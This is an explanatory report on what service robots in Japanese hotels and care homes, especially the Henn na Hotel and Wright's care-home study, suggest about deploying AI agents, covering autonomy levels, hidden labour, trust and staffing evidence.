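# What service robots in hotels, care homes and streets teach about deploying AI agents

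## What are service robots and AI agents, and why compare them?

Service robots are machines that do work for people outside factories, such as carrying meals, cleaning floors, greeting guests or lifting patients. Since about 2015, hotels, care homes, hospitals, shops and restaurants in Japan and elsewhere have used them among staff and customers. AI agents are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or other programs. Each is built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Agents became common in workplaces only in 2025 and 2026.

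Service robots and AI agents have little in common technically, but organisations use them in similar ways. The machine does part of a job and people do the rest, which usually includes preparing the work, handling whatever the machine cannot do and judging how far to rely on it. Organisations began using robots this way years earlier, so researchers have had time to study both the robots that were withdrawn, most famously at Japan's Henn na Hotel, and those that have stayed in daily use.

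### Service robots

The international vocabulary standard for robotics, ISO 8373:2021, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. A service robot is one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025), the annual market report of the industry's trade body, follows the standard with some changes and sorts service robots by what they do, from milking cows to cleaning hulls. The report leaves out military machines and self-driving cars. The 2012 edition of the standard excluded robots in industrial automation, but the 2021 edition dropped that clause, so a wheeled cart that moves parts around a car plant now counts as a service robot. The older, narrower definition suits hotels and hospitals better, because robots there work among guests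 and patients who have had no training with them.

The standard requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy", so a mechanical arm that a person steers from elsewhere is a "robotic device", not a robot. A customer may see no difference between the two. The federation nevertheless counts robotic devices in its figures for home care, surgery and rescue work, where the law may forbid autonomy or the task may need little of it. Sales figures for care robots therefore don't show how much the machines do by themselves.

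A delivery robot shows how service robots and people usually divide work. A staff member loads the robot and enters a destination, the robot plans a route and steers around people in the corridor, and someone unloads it when it arrives.

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together and respond to each other. *What Is Human–Robot Interaction?*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the field from robotics with the example of ASIMO, a humanoid that Honda developed from 2000 to 2018. When ASIMO climbs a staircase, its designers deal only with physics. When it brings coffee to a group of office workers, they must also work out where the people are and how the robot should approach them in a way they find safe and acceptable. Engineers, psychologists, designers and anthropologists all work in the field, and the robots they study are often commercial products. Paro, a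 companion robot shaped like a baby seal, went on sale in Japan in 2006 and in the United States and Europe in 2009. It takes almost no technical skill to run, so health researchers and anthropologists could use it in long studies in ordinary settings. Long studies matter because of the novelty effect, an early interest in a machine that fades with familiarity and inflates the results of short trials.

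### AI agents

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence from the user. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that calls one tool and a program that pursues a goal through many steps may both be called agents, although they need very different tests and amounts of supervision.

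*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an example agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In one version of the example, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides to skip it.

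By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that rates agents by how long their tasks take a human, already needed much longer tasks by the start of the year, because most of those in its first test took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Use is wide but uneven. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey published in August, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The services company Genpact asked a looser question and found that 79% of its respondents had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use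 Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*. Firms also hesitate over how much to let agents do unchecked. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of firms that deploy autonomous agents and let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in VentureBeat's July survey to 56% in August. The drop is so steep for one month that a change in who answered may explain part of it. Effects on the firms themselves were still hard to find early in the year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI of any kind had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

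### From remote control to full autonomy

The usual scale for how much a machine does by itself comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied machines that find and recover objects under water while a person supervises remotely. Their scale has ten levels. At the lowest, a person makes every decision. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, the computer decides and acts without the person.

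*Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* gives a shorter version with examples. Under direct control, the operator makes every movement in real time, as in remote surgery. Under semi-autonomy, the operator steps in occasionally and leaves defined actions to the machine, as search-and-rescue teams do. Mars rover operators go further and write a program each day for a full day of autonomous work. Choosing the level of control is hardest when signals arrive late or the operator can see only part of the scene.

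Autonomy also determines how much of a person's time a robot takes. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study about workers and robots, points out that a fully remote-controlled robot occupies someone for the whole task, whereas a delivery robot takes orders at intervals and runs without oversight in between. During those intervals, the same person can look after other machines. The number of machines one person can supervise at once is called the fan-out.

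Writers on AI agents have adopted this way of thinking more or less directly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents, traces it from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation to the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose. Those five levels depend on what the user still has to do.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
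|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | Controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except in specified risky situations | Gives or refuses a green light in those situations |
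| 5 | Observer | Works with full autonomy | Can only monitor |

On this view, autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. The same agent, with the same model and tools, could run at any of the five levels. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must check with its user before each action, while a simple program that does calculations all day without supervision has a lot. So a firm's decision to let its agents act alone is weak evidence of how good they are.

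A machine can also be more autonomous in some parts of a job than in others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with four functions, each of which can be more or less automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Research on robots in care and therapy has since divided the job more finely. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a 2025 review, records separately whether a person or the robot controls movement, speech, facial expression, lights and display. A robot might roll down a corridor by itself while a person out of sight types every word it speaks. Similarly, an AI agent might search and draft freely but need a person's approval before it spends money.

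The label "fully autonomous" can mislead in another way. The review applies it to robots that carry out every action themselves, even if a person gives them all their tasks, such as fetching food or cleaning.

### Hidden labour, exceptions and trust

Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Some of the changed work is hidden labour, which is human work that an automated service depends on but that customers and buyers do not see and accounts do not record. The idea owes much to *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999). They argued that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or straining muscles, and the indicators change with the context. The podcast Talking About Organizations summarises their cases by saying that the product can be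 in full view while the worker is not. When a robot brings towels to a hotel guest's door, for example, nothing there points to the person who loaded the robot.

An exception is a case where a person must step in because the machine wasn't designed for it or cannot finish it. A robot may meet a lift door that closes too soon, and an agent may reach a login page that requires a password only the user has. Sociologists call the effort of getting things back on track after such surprises "articulation work", and much hidden labour is of this kind.

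Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines overtrust as trust that exceeds the machine's abilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. Both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

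### When a lesson from robots applies to agents

A robot case can inform expectations about AI agents only if the mechanism behind it is also present with agents. A robot and an agent won't necessarily fail in the same way just because both answer customers' questions, and a robot laundry cart may teach us more about a coding agent than a talking robot receptionist does. Three parts of the mechanism need checking in each case: who does the leftover work, how people notice failure, and what determines how much they trust the system.

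Suppose nurses spend time clearing cables off the floor because a robot's wheels cannot cross them. That finding doesn't apply to AI agents, which are software. But if the nurses spend the time checking the robot's deliveries against an order list, the finding is relevant to agents, because somebody has to check an agent's output too.

The comparison is most likely to mislead about how people notice failures. A robot that stops in a corridor blocks the way, so somebody will eventually find it, but an agent's wrong figure in a spreadsheet obstructs nobody and can easily go unnoticed. Evidence that staff quickly found and freed stuck robots would therefore not show that people will notice agents' mistakes. Evidence about remote operators who watch several robots on a screen and miss the one in trouble would be much more relevant, because a person supervising several agents has to pick out the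 failing one in much the same way.

People's trust in agents only partly resembles their trust in robots. According to *What Is Human–Robot Interaction?*, a robot's body prompts people to respond to it somewhat as they would to another person, and they grow frustrated when it cannot live up to that. Agents have no bodies, but Lee and See cite experiments in which people responded socially to plain computer programs. For example, software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed more to users with dominant personalities. An agent's fluent language may therefore prompt some of the social response that a robot's face does. People also seem to be uncertain about what both robots and agents will do. Shome and colleagues, whose study Lassiter and Bent describe, found that some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over, and that some hesitated to give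 an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

Even a case that passes this test may be unrepresentative. Failures reach the public more often than quiet successes. A hotel that gets rid of its robots makes international news, while a hospital whose delivery carts have run without trouble for years does not. Companies create the opposite bias, because they announce launches but rarely announce that a pilot has ended. Well-described cases are therefore good evidence of how a deployment can succeed or fail, but not of how often it does. Sales statistics cover more robots, but the International Federation of Robotics asks suppliers how many machines they sold, which does not show how many are still running a few years later.

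## What happened at Japan's robot hotel?

The best-known withdrawal of service robots happened at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, a city in south-western Japan. In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had got rid of more than half of its 243 robots. Other outlets retold the story as a win for human staff, which is a fair account of the robots that talked to guests. But some of the hotel's other machines worked well, and those outlets left out that the company went on opening hotels and running them with very few people.

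### What Hideo Sawada wanted

The travel group HIS, founded by Hideo Sawada, opened the hotel in July 2015 at Huis Ten Bosch, an amusement park in Sasebo. Kodama (2020), in *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題* ("The possibilities and problems of robot hotels"), traces the plan to a three-year project between the park and a University of Tokyo researcher. Room rates in Japan were rising, and the planners wanted a comfortable hotel at a low price. Wages are the largest cost of running a hotel, so they designed theirs around robots that could do some of the work. Snyder (2015), in *There are robot receptionists at this Japanese hotel*, wrote in its opening week that robots ran the hotel almost entirely, to save labour costs.

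The planners also wanted to save energy. Lights went off when guests left their rooms, and tablets replaced televisions, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The magazine put the robots' share of the hotel's services at 90%, a figure that is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a service. Sawada predicted that robot hotels would spread all over the world in five to ten years, according to the business magazine Raconteur. According to *Henn-na Hotel*, a case study by the hotel consultancy Horwath HTL, he told reporters at the launch to expect 100 hotels by 2021, with robots making up about 90% of the staff.

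"Henn na" means "strange", but the same Japanese character also means "change", and the company promised a hotel that would keep changing. The research group AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility) visited the hotel and interviewed people there for *「変なホテル」訪問* (2016) ("A visit to the Henn na Hotel"). The group learned that the managers had redefined what a good hotel offers, aiming for higher productivity and service that leaves guests alone. It also found that using the robots took a good deal of ingenuity on site, and that staff and guests adapted to them in some ways but not in others.

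According to Horwath HTL, the hotel opened with about 80 robots and had 243 by 2018. In March 2017, HIS opened a second hotel, near Tokyo Disney Resort. The Taiwanese broadcaster PTS reported from the opening that the new hotel had 140 robots of nine kinds and people on site to help maintain them.

### What each robot did, and who took over

At the front desk, guests met a robot that looked like a woman or a dinosaur, but it only gave spoken instructions while they checked themselves in. According to Kodama, the guest pressed one of three numbered buttons on the counter, and the robot told them to fill in a paper form and post it into a box. The guest then moved to a terminal on the right, pressed "check in" on a touch screen and typed in a name, and the terminal issued a card key.

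Osawa, Ema and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of robot hotel*, examined the hotel area by area and found that the receptionists had no speech recognition and reacted only to button presses. Reis, Melão and colleagues (2020) repeated the finding in *Service robots in the hospitality industry*, a review of 397 articles. The dinosaur therefore could not process a guest's question about how to get to the airport. One of the recorded messages, played in NHPR's *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (2019), told guests "don't ask me a difficult question because I am a robot". The receptionists' failure is not evidence of how well a language model would answer guests, because HIS had not put one on the desk.

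Alastair Gale, the Wall Street Journal reporter who spent a night at the hotel, told the programme that the dinosaur could not copy a passport, so an employee came out from behind a curtain and did it. Employees had to stand by every time a guest registered a passport, according to South China Morning Post's *AI fail*, which draws on an interview with Tatsuya Fukuda, the HIS official in charge of developing the chain. This hidden labour shows why automating most of a job may save little. If someone must be on call for foreign guests, the hotel still has to pay that person for the whole shift.

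Accounts of what happened to the robot receptionists conflict. South China Morning Post reported that HIS withdrew the dinosaurs and humanoids from its front desks because they could not answer questions about local sights or airport transport. NHPR reported that the dinosaurs in Sasebo were still there. Reis and colleagues describe a human receptionist starting the process before the guest goes on to a kiosk, where robots offer a greeting and some help. The hotels probably differed. Traveller's *Tokyo's robot hotel, Japan* describes a lifelike android still welcoming guests at the chain's hotel in Ginza, in central Tokyo, but after that it only directed them to the kiosk.

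The luggage carriers were wheeled robots that took bags from the entrance to the rooms. They could not climb stairs or go outdoors, and Gale found that they could not reach most of the rooms. The layout explains why, since the map that Reis and colleagues adapted from Osawa's shows the porter robot's route running through building A and the guest rooms spread over buildings A to C. The carriers also broke down when they got wet, and Kodama reports that two of them had trouble passing each other in a corridor. The company stopped using them and put people back on the job. None of these limits depended on how guests behaved, so a trial run with a suitcase on a rainy day would have exposed most of them.

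Each guest room had a tulip-shaped doll called Churi (sometimes spelled Tulie), which could control the lights, television and temperature by voice command. Guests asked it about flight schedules and the theme park's opening times, as they would a phone assistant, but Raconteur reports that it could not handle these questions. It also struggled with accents. One guest told the Wall Street Journal that Churi woke him repeatedly during the night because it mistook his snoring for a command and kept asking him to repeat it.

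The snoring complaint came to represent the hotel's trouble with its robots, and Kodama gives such complaints as the reason the hotel removed half its robots. Churi could carry out a clear order but couldn't tell when a sound wasn't an order. Better language skills alone would not fix this, and a system that acts on whatever input it receives can likewise mistake text in an email or web page for an order. The fault was especially serious in a hotel whose managers had promised to leave guests alone.

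HIS removed every Churi and brought in a small humanoid called RoBoHoN, according to Kodama. Guests who had trouble with the dolls had been calling the staff, and a long-serving employee quoted in Raconteur found the work easier once those calls stopped.

Churi also explains much of the headline number. With a doll in every room, and about 140 rooms by Raconteur's count, the dolls alone would have made up more than half of the 243 robots. The company's own account, in The People Space's *Are these the first robot redundancies?* (2019), also says that removing Churi greatly reduced the total. The loss of "more than half the robots" could therefore mostly reflect one unpopular product rather than a failure across the hotel. Other kinds were removed too, and Kodama counts 16 that the company stopped using, among them the porters and a concierge robot.

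The cloakroom robot was the success. It is a large mechanical arm, fixed at the entrance, that puts guests' luggage into storage boxes and fetches it again. The Government of Japan (2016) described it as having 49 boxes. The People Space reported that robots handled luggage storage effectively, but concluded that they weren't ready to replace people in front of guests. Unlike the porters, the arm stayed in one spot, each of its boxes had a set place, and guests came to it. It also didn't have to hold a conversation.

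The remaining machines were for decoration or cleaning. A robot in the lobby only appeared to play the piano. According to Raconteur, a guest who visited in 2016 thought about half of the little dancing robots were broken or needed charging. Robots cleaned the corridors and other shared areas, while people cleaned the guest rooms, a job that Osawa and colleagues found the Japanese regard as human work.

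### How many people the hotel needed

Gale found a staff of seven who spent most of their time recharging robots or helping guests the robots had failed to help, and who worked overtime to keep up. HIS likewise told The People Space that having too many robots put a burden on the staff. A robot saves labour only if looking after it takes less time than the job it does, and a doll does nothing useful when it responds to a guest's snoring.

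It is harder to say whether the hotel saved labour overall. Hospitality Net's *Robot-run hotels are here, but guests have mixed reviews* quotes The Economist as saying that the robots saved no labour and that the hotel had to add staff to help and repair them. However, WIRED reported in August 2025 that headcounts at some of the chain's hotels had fallen from about 40 to 8.

| Reported by | Staff | Rooms | What the figure is compared with |
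|---|---|---|---|
| Raconteur, quoting the tourism lecturer Nick Naumov on the cut but not on the rise | 30, then 7, then a rise | 140 | The same hotel at an earlier date |
| Reis and colleagues | 7 | 98 | At least 30 at a conventional hotel of similar size |
| Kodama, Tokyo Bay hotel | 7 | 100 | No comparison |
| Kodama, Haneda airport hotel | 10 | 200 | No comparison |
| The Economist, quoted by Hospitality Net | A rise, with no number | Not given | Staffing before the robots' troubles |
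| WIRED, 2025 | About 8 | Not given | About 40 earlier |

The familiar claim that the hotel cut its staff from 30 to 7 has two versions. According to Naumov, HIS employed 30 people at first and later reduced that number. According to Reis and colleagues, 30 is the number an ordinary hotel of that size would need, so the Henn na Hotel may not have cut any jobs. Reis and colleagues reviewed literature and did not count staff on site, so we can't tell from their paper which version is right.

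It is also unclear which hotel had seven staff. Kodama gives seven people for 100 rooms at the Tokyo Bay hotel, near Disney. Reis and colleagues give 98 rooms, so they are probably describing the same hotel. The Irish Times' *Enjoy your stay* also reports seven, and its illustration shows Tapia, an in-room robot that Kodama places at Tokyo Bay. Gale, however, counted seven at Sasebo. Either both hotels had seven staff or someone mistakenly attributed one hotel's figure to the other.

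The Economist's rise and the fall to seven can both be true. HIS cut its staff to a very low number, but the robots then created more work than seven people could do in their normal hours, so the hotel added overtime and, by Raconteur's account, more people. The robots had raised the workload above what HIS had planned for, but that doesn't mean the hotel ever needed as many people as an ordinary one. In 2018, The Economist found seven employees out of sight, watching over guests and preventing glitches, according to Marginal Revolution's *Japan is not yet the land of robots* (2018). The Irish Times adds that they guarded against theft, since each Tapia cost about €850.

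Headcounts can also leave out a lot of labor. Seven people who each work 40 hours a week can keep fewer than two on duty around the clock, and somebody still has to clean 98 rooms. The figure the hotel gave reporters may cover only one shift or exclude cleaners who work for a contractor. If so, some of the saving is an accounting effect, because people still did work that the figure left out.

### Kiosks, face recognition and unmade beds

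Even if the hotels did run with far fewer people than their rivals, the robots that made them famous may have had little to do with it. Kodama points out that a company interested only in cutting costs would have an unstaffed front desk and let guests check in with a camera and a touch panel. Other hotels already had automatic check-in machines by then. In Sasebo, the terminal beside the dinosaur did a receptionist's work, and it would have done it just as well without the dinosaur.

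Staff also had fewer keys to hand out and replace, because guests registered their faces at reception and face recognition then unlocked their rooms. Vending machines sold the small items that guests would otherwise have asked for at the desk.

The hotel also stopped doing some work. Cleaning and bed-making during a stay cost extra, according to the Government of Japan's article. HIS's hotels have a restaurant but no banqueting or meeting rooms. The conventional hotel with 30 employees in the comparison by Reis and colleagues presumably makes the beds every day, so part of the gap between 30 and 7 employees comes from giving guests less service.

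The employees who remained had much broader jobs. Kodama describes staff at the chain who deal with guests, keep the accounts, look after the equipment and set room prices, where a normal hotel would train a specialist for each. Reis and colleagues conclude from Osawa's work that robots replace tasks rather than whole jobs. At Henn na, a few people could handle the remaining tasks only because each person did nearly all of them.

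Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each cause contributed to the saving. The best evidence is what happened after HIS took robots out. If the talking robots had been doing a large share of the work, the chain should have needed many more people without them, but Kodama found 10 people running 200 rooms at Haneda in 2019, and WIRED's figures are from six years later. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reports don't follow one hotel through the change, and the Tokyo Bay hotel still had 140 robots when Kodama described it. Even so, these figures are hard to explain if the talking robots were the main source of the saving.

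The robots may have made money for the hotel as entertainment. A standard room for two in Sasebo cost ¥39,960, about $340, in January 2016, although the planners had intended a low-cost hotel. Kodama found that most of the chain's room rates in 2019 were between ¥20,000 and ¥40,000, against ¥5,800 to ¥17,000 for a selection of rooms at Dormy Inn, the budget chain that topped that year's satisfaction ranking. The comparison is rough because the Dormy Inn rates are for one person on one August night, but the gap is wide. Journalists and guests gave the hotel free advertising, and some guests reportedly stayed an extra night for the robots. Others called them a gimmick. Kodama doubts that people would keep paying such prices for a novelty, especially business travellers, who mostly want a good room at a fair price.

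Arisa Ema, who worked on the Osawa study, argues in *Tasks and Values* that a company should decide what value it wants to provide to its employees and customers before it looks for a suitable machine. HIS wanted its hotel to be both cheap and amusing. The kiosks and the arm served the first aim, and the dinosaurs served the second. Much of the confusion about whether the hotel "worked" comes from judging the dinosaurs by how much labour they saved.

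### The chain since 2019

Sawada told South China Morning Post that the company would persevere, though using robots had taught him there are "places where they are not needed – or just annoy people". Raconteur's claim that the planned expansion never came is wrong. Kodama counted 13 Henn na hotels in 2019, with plans for 26 by 2022, and Horwath HTL counts about 20 in 2026. That is well short of the hundred Sawada wanted, and Horwath HTL's case study lists the hotel among documented failures. The plan to replace nearly all hotel staff with robots did fail, but the chain is still in business.

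HIS dropped Churi but kept using talking robots, in ways that reflected what it had learned. By the end of March 2019 it had opened three hotels with RoBoHoN in them, two in Osaka and one in Kyoto, according to the Japanese industry group MCPC. At two of the three, RoBoHoN stood at the front desk and gave spoken answers on topics that guests chose from a tablet menu in Japanese, English, Chinese or Korean. In one of the Osaka hotels, 19 RoBoHoNs danced together in the lobby every hour. Guests had their own RoBoHoN only on one 15-room floor of the other Osaka hotel, where it answered questions about things like the check-out time and the Wi-Fi password. A menu limits guests to questions the robot can answer, which removes most of the misunderstandings that had made work for the staff in Sasebo.

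In-room robots also brought a new risk. Kodama cites a report that a security flaw in Tapia could let a malicious guest tamper with the robot and later watch and listen to other guests remotely. Front desk staff would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Robots at the hotel now do less than HIS advertised in 2015. Kiosks and other single-purpose machines handle routine steps, androids and robot dinosaurs entertain guests, and a guest with a problem can phone a person. In September 2026, The Telegraph called the people working behind the scenes "stagehands". Two studies have looked at the guests. *What causes the adoption failure of service robots?* (Bhimasta and Kuo, 2019) draws on online reviews, and *Konnichiwa, Mr. Robot* (Leung, 2024) draws on in-person observation of visitors.

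Pudu Robotics, a Chinese maker of service robots, and a state-owned tourism company plan to try the original idea again. Their hotel is due to open in 2027 on an artificial island that is part of the sea crossing between Shenzhen and Zhongshan. *A Shenzhen hotel plans to use a fully robotic staff* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the partners intend robots to do every job in the building, with a different model for each task, much as in Sasebo. In Pudu's demonstration, a luggage robot that can carry 300 kilograms took the lift by itself, which would have solved part of the problem with Sasebo's robot porters. Other machines cleaned, made coffee and delivered snacks.

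Hotel robots already had a fair record at carrying and cleaning, so the demonstration covers the easier part of the plan. The harder part is registering passports, dealing with complaints and recharging the machines, which Sasebo's seven employees did. When the hotel opens, the useful figure will be the hours people work there, including contractors, per occupied room.

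## Did robots save work for the staff beside them?

Nobody has published the hours people worked at the Henn na Hotel, so we can't use it to tell whether robots save labour. Japanese care homes offer better evidence. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a home that tried three robots, and he concluded that they made more work for the staff. Economists who surveyed hundreds of homes found that those with robots had more staff and less trouble keeping them. These findings are compatible, and neither shows that robots cut the hours of human work a home needs.

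The Japanese government hoped that robots would save work for care staff. It projected a shortage of about 380,000 care workers by 2025 and, more recently, one of 570,000 by 2040. By 2018 it had spent more than $300 million on care robots, whose worldwide sales came to only $48 million, according to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*.

### Seven months at Sakura

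The home, which Wright calls by the pseudonym Sakura, is publicly funded and is in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo. In a 2019 article, Wright reported that it had 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time, and 80 residents with an average age of 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. He watched the staff at work before, during and after the robot trials. The trials lasted six weeks, according to Anne Allison's review of Wright's 2023 book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

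The home tried three robots: Hug, which lifts a person out of a bed or chair; Paro, a robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid meant to lead recreation sessions. All three added tasks for staff. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes an article in which Wright observed that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to fetch the robots, start them up, operate them, clean them and put them away. They also had to keep watch while a robot was running and explain the robots to residents, many of whom had dementia and needed the explanation again.

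Hug added steps to the job of moving a resident. Staff had to move Hug itself before they could use it, as Hundt (2024) points out in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, whereas two care workers who lift a resident by hand have no machine to fetch or park. Hug was also too big for some of the rooms and corridors, and it caused traffic jams in a building where people were constantly on the move.

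Pepper needed people in a different way. Marshall reads the book as showing that the robots were worth little to residents unless staff took part at the same time. *Exploring Human Robot Interaction with the Elderly* (2020) reports a similar result from a separate trial of 20 group sessions with Pepper over ten weeks in a care home. The researchers also interviewed 11 residents and caregivers. The residents enjoyed the exercises and took part, but someone had to moderate the sessions and control the robot. A home that uses Pepper for an exercise class therefore still has to send a member of staff, so it may get a better class but doesn't save staff time.

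The robots also changed the kind of work staff did. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with the anthropologist Jason Danely, Wright says that talking with residents and building relationships gave way to moving the robot and looking after it. He concluded in his 2019 article that the robots "displaced rather than replaced human labor" and raised the home's costs. Much of the added work was also hidden, because a supplier's estimate of the time a lifter saves is unlikely to include the time spent fetching it from a cupboard.

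The manager of Sakura decided that none of the three robots had saved enough time, and the home adopted none of them. Wright's interviews elsewhere suggest that giving staff more than six weeks to get used to the machines would not have helped much. Managers and staff at several Japanese homes that had bought robots, and people at the companies that made them, gave him substantial evidence that the homes had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. He also cites a study of care facilities in Denmark, where staff rejected Telenoid, a Japanese robot that a remote operator speaks through, because it took up extra time.

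### Why staff refused the lifter and kept the vacuum cleaner

Wright found that the staff at Sakura rejected Hug, a lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots, although it was the one that ought to have succeeded. More than 80% of the care workers there reported back pain. Marshall reports that a resident who cannot stand needs lifting about eight times a day. Allison puts the total at 400 lifts a day, which would mean that the staff were lifting about 50 of the 80 residents. The government's 2015 robot strategy said that lifting robots should reduce back pain among care workers.

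One of them told Wright that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". The staff wanted to care for people with their own hands, and they thought it disrespectful to lift an old person by machine. Staff and residents also did much of their joking and gossiping during lifts. Wright describes the engineers' view as "algorithmic care", in which care is a series of separate physical and verbal steps, each of which a machine could take over. On that view a lift only moves a body from a bed to a chair, but for the staff it was also a minute or so with the resident, which became time with a machine when they used Hug.

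It is hard to tell whether staff objected to Hug on principle or because it was inconvenient. Those who found it slow and bulky had good reason to dislike it, and may have called it "disrespectful" because that was a more dignified objection. Hug's drawbacks also appeared sooner than its benefits. A care worker notices the walk to fetch a lifter the first time, but a healthier back might take years to show, long after a six-week trial ends.

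The staff were not against technology in general. They already kept their records on iPads, and Sakura later adopted robot vacuum cleaners. Wright's explanation is that the vacuum cleaners hoovered and mopped the floors, a job the care workers did not want. A vacuum cleaner also doesn't touch residents, and nobody has to explain it or stand beside it.

Vogt and König (2021), in *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, came to a similar view after visiting four care homes around Tokyo and Osaka in early 2019. They argue that software saved staff time, mainly on record-keeping, while robotic devices did not. The software could also help foreign care workers fill in patient records in Japanese. They thought robots had some potential to reduce physical strain, but staff were reluctant to use them and often had to work around them to finish a task. Vogt and König spent about half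 a day in each home and relied mostly on its managers, so their study is much thinner than Wright's. It is still useful because the managers had hoped robots would help them keep staff, so they had little reason to play down the benefits.

### Was Paro better than the staff thought?

Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher, accepts most of Wright's argument and calls the book essential reading, but thinks it may be unfair to Paro. He bases his objection on the case of Ito, a resident who had dementia and was fond of animals. She grew very attached to the seal, wanted to eat with it, took it to her room to be alone with it, and spoke to people less often. Some staff thought Paro was good for her, but others worried that it was making her dementia worse by drawing her into a world of her own.

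Hundt replies that nobody found out how Ito saw it. A care home is noisy and crowded, and some people with dementia or autism find such places overwhelming. Ito may have been using Paro to calm herself, or as an acceptable excuse to leave the room. He points to a hospital study in which people with dementia described Paro as calming and good company. If Ito's case was similar, taking the seal away and pressing her to socialise would have deprived her of something that was helping her.

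Hundt offers this as a possibility and warns that it might not apply to any particular resident in the book. It still exposes a gap, because the judgement that Paro failed came mostly from the people who had to look after it. But Paro could have been good for Ito without saving the staff any work. Hundt lists added staff workload among the known barriers to using Paro, along with its cost and the risk of infection. Wright mentions a home that reorganised its routines because residents reacted so strongly to the seal that caregivers had to observe them more carefully. So Hundt's objection, if it is right, gives a home a reason to accept the extra work.

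### What regional subsidies revealed

Sakura was one home, and others could have had better results. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (updated May 2026), covers 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. The 223 homes with robots averaged 48 care workers, against 40 in the others. But they were also larger, had slightly frailer residents and were more likely to have a manager in charge of personnel. A simple comparison of the two groups is therefore misleading, as most of the gap in staffing could come from the homes' size.

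The economists needed a reason for buying robots that was unrelated to how a home was run, so they used subsidies. From 2015, Japan's central government gave each of the country's 47 prefectures money to improve care, and some spent part of it on helping homes buy robots. By 2017, a subsidy typically covered half the price of a robot, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000). The number of robots that prefectures planned to subsidise ranged from none to more than one per nursing home.

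If two similar homes sit on either side of a prefectural border, the one in the prefecture with the more generous subsidy is more likely to buy a robot because of where it is. If homes in generous prefectures also have more staff, and if the subsidy could affect staffing only through robots, then the robots must have caused the difference. Economists call a subsidy used this way an instrumental variable. The researchers first estimated how much a prefecture's plan raised the chance that a home had a robot, then compared staffing across homes using only the part of that chance due to the plan. Each extra planned robot per home raised the chance by about 43 percentage points, so the average plan of 0.21 robots per home raised it by about 9 points.

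| Outcome for homes with robots | Simple comparison, allowing for size and other differences | Estimate from the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more (could be chance) | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All employees | 6% more (weak evidence) | About 26% more |
| Care workers in regular jobs | 3% more (could be chance) | 8% fewer (could be chance) |
| Care workers in non-regular jobs | 8% more (could be chance) | About double |
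| Nurses in non-regular jobs | 4% more (could be chance) | 78% more |
| Managers who call keeping staff a problem | 2 points fewer (could be chance) | 26 points fewer |

Regular employees in Japan have open-ended contracts and usually work full time. Non-regular employees have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. All the growth was in non-regular jobs.

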